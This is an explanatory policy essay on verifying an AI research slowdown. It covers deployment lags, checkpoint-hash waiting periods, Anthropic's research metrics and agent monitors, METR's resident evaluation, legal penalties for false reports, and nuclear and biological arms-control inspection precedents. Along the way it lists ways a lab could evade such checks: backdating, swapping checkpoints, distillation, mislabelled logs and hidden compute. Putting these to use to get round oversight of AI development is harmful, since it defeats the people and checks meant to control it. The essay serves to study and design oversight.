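In August, the AI Futures Project proposed a much longer wait. Under its proposal, only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier could do or assist with AI research. A rule like this is called a deployment lag.

The lag becomes stricter as progress speeds up. Suppose again that each generation makes research 1.3 times as fast. If a new one arrives every six months, a nine-month-old model is one and a half generations behind, and research with the newest model would be about 1.5 times as fast as with the old one. If one arrives every two months, the old model is four and a half generations behind and the gap grows to about 3.3 times. By contrast, most of the delay from a cap on the share of compute comes early on. The AI Futures Project thinks the lag might also appeal to people who doubt that rapid self-improvement will happen. If those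 doubters are right, the lag will slow research very little.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) consider caps about as good as lags or slightly better, though they say they may well change their minds. A cap would slow research immediately, while a lag would bring more of its benefits over the long term. They would ideally use both, but if one proved much easier to adopt, they would push for that one. Evan Hubinger prefers restricting internal use of models over shifting compute, but he mostly has in mind a system based on risk assessments, so he and they are not comparing quite the same policies.

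They also distinguish a lag from a freeze. A freeze bars any model above a set level of capability from doing AI research, however long the lab waits. Under a lag, the best model a lab can use for research keeps improving, but always stays some months behind the frontier. A freeze could eventually stop AI from speeding up research any further, although people and permitted models could still make progress.

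Each rule could cover only the lab's own use of the new model, or customers' use as well. If it covered only the lab, rivals could buy access to the model and use it for their own research while the lab had to wait. Extending the rule to customers would prevent this, but the lab would then have to detect AI research among everything else its customers do.

Labs usually use new models before the public does. With a long internal lag, such as nine months, the public could often have them first, which the AI Futures Project thinks would help society respond to what AI can do.

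The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would make that order compulsory. He supports Amodei's longer wait but would have it begin only when the lab releases the model to the public, as AdamYedidia (2026) explains in *Dwarkesh on public model release*. Patel argues that using a model to build its successor is riskier than letting the public use it, even though people might misuse it, so a lab that doesn't trust its safeguards enough to release a model shouldn't use it to build the next one.

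Patel's version has a practical advantage, because everyone can see when a model comes out. It would also stop a lab from using a powerful unreleased model at full speed for research. But it gives an impatient lab a reason to release a model before its protections against misuse are ready. Patel thinks that releasing ever more advanced models may become very unpopular, and that labs may worry about how governments will react. Under his rule, a lab that decided not to release a model for these reasons could never use it for research either.

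### When the clock starts

Anthropic's wait begins when training ends, but that date isn't obvious, because a lab may train some checkpoints further and make small repairs after it has begun to use the model. If the lab alone decides which version is final, it can backdate the start of the wait.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026, on LessWrong) proposes a stricter rule. For each checkpoint it might want to use, the lab would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights. The lab could use the checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days after it sends the hash. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90, partly because some faults, such as those that appear only in very long tasks or in large groups of agents, take longer to find in more capable models.

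The hash doesn't reveal the weights, but changing even one weight produces a different hash, so an auditor can later check that the model in use is the one the lab registered. But even a harmless repair on the thirteenth day would change the hash, and the model would be recorded as new. The rule therefore has to specify which changes restart the waiting period. If every change does, labs may put off fixing faults, but if none does, a lab could register a weak version and swap in a much stronger one.

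Annawang deals with partly trained models by applying the rule to whole model families. A family falls under the rule as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. This prevents a lab from reaching a much stronger model through a series of steps that each look too minor to count. The lab would face a penalty if it said a family was exempt and later found that it wasn't.

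The lab could keep training a checkpoint during the waiting period. Annawang considered blocking that too, but thought a ban would lead labs to register fewer checkpoints for testing and would let unused research ideas pile up. Allowing the training is quite generous, since a lab could use reinforcement learning to make the model considerably stronger in that time without giving it any research to do.

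The auditor could make an emergency exception if a harmful model was already causing damage and the lab had just trained one that could counter it. The exception would allow early use of that one checkpoint, for that incident only. The body that set the standard would then confirm or revoke the permission.

Distillation, in which a lab trains one model to imitate another's answers, needs its own rule. During the wait, the lab could have the new model answer a million research problems, train an older model on the answers, and use the improved older model for research, all without assigning the new model to a research job. To prevent this, the rule could count producing such training data as capabilities research, and give any distilled model the same start date as the newest model it learned from.

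### The records that would confirm a wait

To check Anthropic's 14-day hold, an outsider would need to connect the model to the work it did. The lab's access records would show which staff, accounts and agents could run the model, and from what date. If they showed that only the safety team had access until the fifteenth day, that would complete most of the check.

If other people had access, the outsider would need the job logs. Dean and Larsen suggest in a supplement to their plan that their compute disclosures could be used to verify deployment lags. The sample database on their site includes an internal job on a model called "m6-preview" and two customer jobs on "m5" and "m5-mini". The outsider would look up when the lab registered m6-preview, find every job that ran on it before the wait ended, and follow the links to any research those jobs launched.

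Suppose the lab registers m6-preview on 1 March and an agent running on it starts a training job on 9 March. The entry for the training job doesn't name the agent's model, so the inspector has to trace the job back to the agent to see which model it was using. The inspector also needs the model's fingerprint, because the lab could record m6-preview as m5 in the log.

The inspector would then have to decide whether the job was capabilities research or safety work. A compute cap has the same problem. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. Annawang's rule avoids much of the problem because it permits only safety testing during the wait. Anthropic's version leaves the inspector more to judge because it allows any safety work on a model that the company has approved.

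Logs can also miss the most valuable help. A researcher might describe a failed experiment to the new model, read its suggestion, and then use the old model to write the code for the next attempt. Nothing would link the new model to the resulting job. Only the transcript of the conversation would show what had happened, and an inspector would have to find it among a great many others.

A lab would need far less hidden compute to violate a waiting period than to violate a compute cap. If a lab's research were capped at 200,000 chips, 10,000 undeclared chips would add only 5%. But those same chips could run many copies of a model that the lab was supposed to be holding back, and those copies could plan experiments for the entire lab. A waiting period therefore depends on the verified compute accounts that Lifland recommends, even though the rule doesn't mention compute.

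## The case for published measurements and resident evaluators

Only the lab has the records needed to check a waiting period or a compute cap. Some people would therefore start by having labs regularly publish figures on their own research and having resident evaluators check those figures against the lab's internal data. In his September essay, Amodei called these evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

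Labs could start doing this before they agree on any limit. A year of published figures would also give others a baseline for judging a lab's later slowdown.

### Anthropic's three measures

Anthropic began on 17 September, a few days after Amodei's essay. The three measures that Anthropic proposed cover how much of its AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and where its compute goes. It described its methods so that other labs could use them too, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. A Korean account of the release, 박정환's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), lists the values and what an outsider would need to check them:

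| Measure | What Anthropic counts | Value | What an outside check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of research | Research work, graded by how much autonomy Claude had | August: Claude led 26%, collaborated or led in over 90%, and did none fully alone | A common method, and someone else's test of the AI judge |
| Oversight of agents | Share of actions that pass through a monitor, speed of review, share escalated or blocked | August: 100% monitored, 0.002% blocked, about 50 human reviews a week | The detection rate for known misbehaviour, and independent attacks on the system |
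| Allocation of compute | Share of research compute that goes to safety | 13–20 July: 6% | Published definitions, and a rerun of the classifier on a random sample of jobs |

Anthropic's main worry about the first measure is that the model will shift from collaborating to leading, and start making consequential choices such as what direction the research should take. Because an AI model does the grading, a stricter judge could lower the score without any change in the research.

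Anthropic had about 30,000 agents active at once on its busiest internal platform, and its monitors blocked one action in 50,000. That rate would be reassuring if the monitors catch nearly all misbehaviour, but alarming if they miss a lot of it. An outsider could test this by planting known misbehaviour and counting how often the monitors detect it.

Anthropic surveyed its compute use for a single week. One week can be unusual, for instance because a large training run has just started, and a company that picks its own week could pick a flattering one. Accounts of the release also disagree about what another figure, 12%, measures. 박정환 gives it as safety's share of the research that AI leads, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives it as the share of research compute that goes to AI-driven work. Only the first reading would mean that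 safety gets a larger share of AI-led research than of research as a whole. Published definitions matter because they would show which reading is correct.

None of the three measures tracks the speed of research. If Anthropic halved or doubled all of its research tomorrow, Claude could still lead 26% of it and safety could still get 6% of the compute. The measures help show who does the research and whether anyone is watching, but finding out whether research has slowed requires amounts as well as shares.

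### What a log of experiments would add

A throughput log would record the amounts. It would be a much simpler document than the job database that Dean and Larsen want, and could consist of four weekly totals:

| Entry | What should happen in a slowdown | How the entry could fall without one |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs started | Fewer runs | The lab combines several small tests into one run |
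| GPU-hours per run | Smaller runs, or no change if the lab just does fewer | A better method gets the same result from less compute |
| Tokens that agents use | Fewer tokens | A newer model finishes the same task in fewer steps |
| Changes merged into the code | Fewer changes | Agents put more into each change |

Even accurate totals can mislead, because a lab can make faster progress with fewer experiments. Suppose a lab runs 1,000 experiments a month and 2% of them produce an improvement it keeps. It then cuts back to 500, and the success rate rises to 5%. The logged number of experiments has fallen by half, but the lab now finds 25 improvements a month instead of 20. Some rise in the success rate is likely after any cut, since researchers will drop their least promising ideas first. A rise this large would probably also require better judgement about what to try, which labs hope their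 next models will have.

Conversely, activity can rise sharply with little gain in results. A commenter on a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, describes testing more product ideas at lower cost while finding good ones about as often as before. A log of that work would show a boom in activity.

Kwa tries to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers have become from the amount of code they merge. Amdahl's law again complicates the estimate. If researchers used to spend half their time on other work, and that work strictly limits how much code they need, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise, so either the other work has sped up as well or much of the extra code adds little. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

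A better log would include how many experiments changed the recipe for the next model and how much compute each change saved. Labs are very unlikely to publish these results because rivals would want them. The same secrecy hinders treaties. A resident evaluator could read the results in private and report only whether they had risen or fallen.

### Why staff surveys are weak evidence

Labs also ask their researchers how much AI helps them. Anthropic relied partly on such a survey when it argued, in its February 2026 risk report, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, but thought its evidence was not enough to establish it.

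METR's criticisms of the survey would apply to most surveys of this kind. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions could have influenced the replies. METR had found in earlier research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

One answer can matter a lot in a small survey, and a survey that finds no problem may have included too few people. If none of 20 researchers thinks a model could do a colleague's job, the true share across a large company could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. METR wanted a bigger sample, finer answer options and other evidence that would give earlier warning. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could fully automate it, a possibility missing from the report's argument.

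Outsiders could not have repeated the exercise. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

Even a perfect survey would not settle how much the reported gains speed up research. Anthropic's staff put their own productivity gain at about four times. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that speeding up researchers' work about five times would be enough, while the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight. A fourfold gain is therefore close to doubling progress by Redwood's guess, but far from it by Anthropic's estimate.

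### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, is the best test so far of what outsiders can learn from inside a lab. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, holding about 15 interviews and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

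METR's access to Anthropic was deep but incomplete. METR saw metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or the unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

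METR's estimate that progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's capabilities index, on which METR got several answers:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
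| Other reasonable ways to analyse the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR gave two possible explanations for the last row. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. It matters which is right, because a 1.4-fold speed-up would be much smaller than a doubling.

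METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but was substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, and was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's share falls below half after allowing for the extra research compute that a lab would buy to keep its faster researchers busy. Both agree that research has accelerated, but anyone deciding which input to limit also needs to know the cause.

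Coverage for the general public left out some of the finding's qualifications. According to the summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The summary omits the finding's restriction to well-specified tasks. Lorica points out that nobody knows how far the result extends to messier work.

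Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, but otherwise no change of pace. The internal data on unreleased models rule out that reading. METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### What Anthropic redacted, and what METR found anyway

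Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, but METR could state whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR stated both, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Readers therefore know roughly how much evidence was redacted, but cannot tell whether METR interpreted it well. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to research accelerating further over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers who doubt METR's finding have almost nothing to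 examine.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had warned in September against relying on this kind of trust. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argued that outsiders should only have to trust evaluators not to lie, without also having to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions. Publishing the evidence also lets other scientists judge which evaluators are good, and makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones.

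She also thinks that talk of "verifying" labs' safety claims is premature, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. This is a fair criticism of a claim such as "our models are safe", but it applies less to a promise to start no pretraining before January, which is precise enough for someone with the job records to check.

Private access did let METR test one public statement. Anthropic's August risk report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called that more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers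 more than "less than two".

Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research is also a doubling, so the wording mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The public sentence may well have been true, but nobody outside the company could have known how close a call it was without reading both versions. This is probably the strongest argument for having evaluators inside.

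### Could the same method detect a halving?

If a lab's research pace had doubled and the lab then halved it, the pace would return to roughly its 2024–25 rate. With a year of data like METR's, an analyst could probably detect that slowdown. METR's main interval is 1.5 to 2.8. If the new pace were 0.95 times the old baseline and the interval kept the same proportions, it would run from about 0.75 to 1.4, just below the present interval.

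An analyst with less than a year of data would have a harder time. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump at Mythos Preview, reports Anthropic's index growing by 28.8 points a year after Claude Opus 4.5. At half that rate, the shortfall would build up slowly:

| Time since the slowdown | Expected gain at full pace | Gain at half pace | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 3.3 points | 1.7 | 1.7 |
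| 3 months | 7.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 6 months | 14.4 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 12 months | 28.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |

Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on its public index, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. If a new model's score is that uncertain, a shortfall of 3.6 points could easily be noise, though one of 7.2 points would be more convincing. Anthropic's internal version uses many more benchmarks and may be more precise, and testing several models would give better evidence than testing one. But a model that appears two months into a slowdown was mostly trained before the slowdown began, which further delays the first visible effect, probably beyond half a year.

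The choice of starting date can affect the measured result more than the slowdown itself does. The same analysis of Mythos Preview gives a speed-up of 1.86 times if the trend changes at Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times if it changes one model later, at Opus 4.6. A lab that wanted to show restraint could look for a date that made its progress appear to slow, so the lab and its evaluators would need to agree on the method and the date beforehand.

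Some existing tools test only for acceleration. Two of the curves Epoch AI fits to check whether progress has sped up, the quadratic and the logarithmic, can bend upwards but not downwards. An analyst looking for a slowdown would have to remove that restriction or use the version that joins two straight lines at a break. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated by 90% in April 2024, but it compared two-year periods and used data that include a model from November 2025, 19 months after the change.

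A throughput log would reveal a slowdown much sooner than the index. If a lab normally starts 2,000 experiments a week and the number varies by a fifth, a fall to 1,000 would be clear within a week or two. The index would show months later whether running fewer experiments had made any difference to the lab's models.

### The terms for resident evaluators

Anthropic changed its terms during 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on 20 October but which was arranged earlier, reports that the company could veto publication and redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but it also had less to protect, because the review drew only on the risk report, whereas the acceleration assessment drew on Anthropic's research data. Still, the contrast suggests that a lab will discuss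 its safety problems more freely than the speed and methods of its research. Proof of a slowdown would consist largely of information about that speed and those methods.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), from 15 October, announced better terms for METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed a month later with four organisations:

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
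|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Scope | Internal tools and systems, at about the level of Anthropic's own risk team | A scope agreed with each organisation |
| Right to publish | Yes, and Anthropic has no veto | Yes, independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Delay | METR's November report came out a week after its fieldwork ended | OpenAI can request a delay |

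METR's staff also have company hardware and desks, according to a Japanese report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

METR's broad access at Anthropic looks more useful for checking a slowdown than OpenAI's agreed scopes. An evaluator with a general brief can follow a lead from the job records to a planning document, while one whose scope covers only alignment tests, for example, might never see the cluster. On the other hand, OpenAI has four organisations with different skills, and a company would find it harder to win over all of them. Late reporting is a bigger problem for a slowdown than for most subjects, because a rival has to decide now whether to keep its side of a bargain, and a report that confirmed a six-week pause three months later would be of little help.

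Access alone is also not enough. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

Gyges rejects the whole arrangement. He thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that the company can take away any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the independence rules for accountants.

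METR's record since then counts against the idea that it is lenient with Anthropic. It has said publicly that Anthropic's August statement was less informative than it should have been, and that the company removed most of the best evidence from its November report. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Bank supervisors have legal authority to demand documents, and a bank cannot turn the supervisors away, but Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Other labs would notice if it did, though, and might reasonably conclude that Anthropic had something to hide.

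### What a false report would cost

At present a lab that published a false figure would risk mainly its reputation. Three bodies of law could raise the price.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids large frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their published safety frameworks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a lab's framework included a promise to publish its compute figures, a false report could break this law, which is why Dean and Larsen suggest starting with such a promise. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If each report counted as one violation, a year of false fortnightly reports would cost at most $26 million, which would not deter a company that expected to overtake its rivals.

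Anthropic, a listed company since 19 November, could owe much larger sums under securities law. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable to investors for material errors in its registration statement, even innocent ones. Anthropic said in its registration statement that it had met its threshold for accelerated research, so that claim carries more legal weight than anything on its blog. For other public statements, including blog posts, the main rule is the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, which requires proof that the company misled investors knowingly or recklessly. If the figures went into quarterly reports, the chief executive would have to certify those reports personally.

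But securities law protects investors, and a broken promise to slow down might not hurt them. Shareholders who sue under Rule 10b-5 have to show that the deception cost them money. If a lab secretly kept its research at full speed and gained a lead, its shares might rise. The SEC can act without proving a loss, but only if a reasonable investor would consider the false statement important. The law is also more lenient about plans than about facts. A listed company has considerable protection if it says it intends to slow down, with suitable warnings, and then doesn't, but not if it makes a false statement about how many GPU-hours it used in July.

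Omissions are harder to punish than false statements. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main clause of Rule 10b-5, although a half-truth can. A lab that reported one cluster accurately and never claimed that the report was complete might therefore have a defence. Dean and Larsen recommend that each report explicitly deny the evasions that worry them most, such as using outside compute or mislabelling capabilities research. If the lab had done any of these things, its denial would be a false statement rather than an omission.

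All of this depends on someone finding out, and employees are the most likely to. SB 53's specific whistleblower protections cover staff who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on the pretraining team would be among the first to notice an unreported run but may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law is broader and protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of any law. Now that Anthropic is listed, federal law also protects its employees if they report suspected securities fraud. The Commission can pay a whistleblower 10–30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million.

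An unreported training run is fraud only if it contradicts something the company has told investors. Without a published figure or promise, an employee who sees the lab speeding up its automated research may have no violation to report. Resident evaluators are in an even weaker position because they do not work for the lab, so laws that protect its employees may not cover them. What they can disclose depends largely on the agreement that gave them access.

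## The case for inspections modelled on arms control

Evaluators may be enough to reassure the public, even if the lab can end their access at any time. Rival labs and foreign governments would lose more if the lab deceived them, so they are likely to believe only a slowdown they can inspect. Anthropic, which makes its own pause conditional on such verification, cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as evidence that adversaries can build the necessary verification systems.

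The record of nuclear inspection is fairly encouraging. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examined treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, US–Soviet limits on missiles, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure. But few states are known to have seriously tried to beat these systems, and weaker early versions missed several secret weapons programmes. Baker did most of the study as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team.

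### Inspectors at the factory gate

The INF Treaty, which came into force on 1 June 1988, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846 by May 1991, while inspectors from the other side watched. Each side declared where it kept its missiles, and the other could visit at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and less often later. By June 1994 each had made 105 of these visits, the most the treaty allowed.

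Destroying old missiles didn't prove that nobody was making new ones. The Soviet Union wanted to keep assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, at a plant in Votkinsk that had also assembled the banned SS-20. The two missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railway wagons. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how up to 30 American inspectors could live beside the plant and watch its gates around the clock for up to 13 years, but could not go inside. They could weigh and measure any wagon big enough to hold an SS-20, and use an imaging device to find the length and diameter of the missile inside. Eight times a year they could also have a canister opened. A difference of 20 centimetres could distinguish a banned missile from a legal one, because the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07.

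Like the Soviet Union at Votkinsk, a lab that slowed its research would carry on with permitted work, such as serving customers, using chips that could equally well do capabilities research. Inspectors at the gate of a data centre could count the chips going in and out, because thousands of them are hard to move unnoticed. They could not count models this way, because a model's weights can leave through a network cable or on a drive in someone's pocket, whereas an SS-20 needed a railway wagon. Inspectors would also have no equivalent of the 20 centimetres for telling capabilities research from safety research.

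The treaty also set up a joint commission to settle disputes. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the monitoring at Votkinsk and its American counterpart in Magna, Utah, took up much of the commission's first 18 months. Labs that agreed to slow down would probably need a similar commission, since they already disagree about what counts as capabilities research.

The one serious accusation of secret cheating came more than a decade after the inspections had ended. The United States raised concerns about Russian violations from at least 2013 and left the treaty in 2019, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*. The accusation concerned flight tests of a banned missile. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring, which was mostly done from a distance, had been adequate.

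### Accounting for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a problem closer to an AI inspector's, because civilian power stations use materials that can also go into bombs. Nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to make them, and most of these states report their nuclear material to the agency. For each plant, the inspectors check a simple account:

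unaccounted material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

They count and weigh containers, take samples, seal stores and leave cameras running. How closely they look depends partly on the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. How often they look depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA uses these figures:

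| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Inspectors typically return every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion.

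In an AI lab, the natural thing to account for is compute. Nobody can store a GPU-hour, so the calculation is even simpler:

unaccounted GPU-hours = chips × hours − GPU-hours in the log, including idle time

A 1% error, which would be acceptable in most audits, could hide a great deal of research at a large AI lab. A lab with a million chips has 720 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors who accounted for 99% of them would miss 7.2 million. That would be enough for 2,400 research projects of the size that Owen and Bye gave their agents. It would also be enough for a training run above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, if the chips ran at a third of their rated speed.

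The significant quantity for compute would depend on what the lab had promised. For a pause in pretraining, it could be the large amount of compute needed for one frontier training run. For a waiting period, it would have to be much smaller, because a lab could break one with far less hidden compute. The quantity would also shrink over time as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a given model, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1970. Critics already say that the IAEA's quantities are two to eight times too high.

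The time available to detect a violation would vary in the same way. Monthly visits might catch a hidden frontier training run before the lab finished it, but a lab could begin and finish a violation of a 14-day waiting period between two visits.

Several of the tricks the IAEA watches for would also work with chips. A state can falsify its records, borrow material from another plant for an inspection, or replace real fuel with dummy fuel. A lab could rent chips for the week of the visit, or leave dead ones in its racks.

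According to Baker, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity from a plant under these safeguards. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities instead. Iraq's programme operated in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, and it came close to producing a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War exposed it. The inspectors had been checking whether what Iraq declared was correct, but Iraq had not declared everything.

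The agency then negotiated stronger agreements, called Additional Protocols, which let inspectors visit almost any location in a country, with some exceptions, to resolve a suspicion. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and test the cloth for particles of nuclear material. They rely mostly on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. Even with these powers, they need a long time to establish that nothing is hidden. For 2024, the agency could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of the 137 states with both kinds of agreement, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. It was still checking for undeclared material in 61 others.

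Undeclared compute would be harder to detect than undeclared uranium in one respect, because uranium leaves particles behind and a deleted training run leaves nothing comparable in the building. Paperwork could partly make up for this. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that the agency later concluded was very likely a reactor. If a lab had to account for every large purchase of chips and electricity, inspectors could catch a false explanation in the same way.

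Cost would probably not be the main obstacle. The IAEA's worldwide verification budget was about $150 million in 2022, far less than a leading lab spends on computing.

### Lists, serial numbers and short-notice visits

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, let each side keep a large arsenal. It capped each side's deployed warheads at 1,550 and deployed missiles and bombers at 700, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. This makes it a closer precedent for a slowdown than the INF Treaty, which required each side to eliminate a whole class of missiles.

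According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the two governments had to exchange full lists of their forces within 45 days and update them every six months. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before certain new missiles left Votkinsk, so that American satellites could follow them. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. In some, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover to conceal their design.

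For a lab, the equivalent would be a register of chips and data centres, with a serial number for every chip. The lab would report each large movement of chips, and an inspector would pick a site at short notice and compare it with the register. A fingerprint of a model's weights could serve as its serial number.

Requiring a lab to report a figure for each site is useful even when inspectors can't visit every site. Inspectors would have to visit nearly every data centre to disprove a single total, but one wrong site figure would disprove a detailed report. With 40 sites and ten random visits a year, they would have a 25% chance of visiting any particular site that year, and a much better chance of visiting at least one site with a false figure if the lab had falsified several.

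Inspections can work well for years, but inspectors cannot force a host to let them back in. By 2021 the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 21,727 notifications under New START, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. The system then broke down for political reasons. Russia has not allowed inspections since 2022, and it stopped sending data and notifications after announcing its suspension of the treaty in 2023, according to the US State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

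### A ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of a ban without inspections. It came into force in 1975 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositary governments, along with Britain and the United States, and it secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines, did much of the work. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the programme's true scale mainly from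 defectors, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Inspectors would have had trouble deciding what to count. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a small stock can become a large one within days. The convention therefore bans biological agents according to their purpose, and permits types and quantities that peaceful uses justify. A limit on capabilities research has the same difficulty. Inspectors at an AI lab could count chips, a considerable advantage over the biological case, but the count wouldn't show the purpose of the work.

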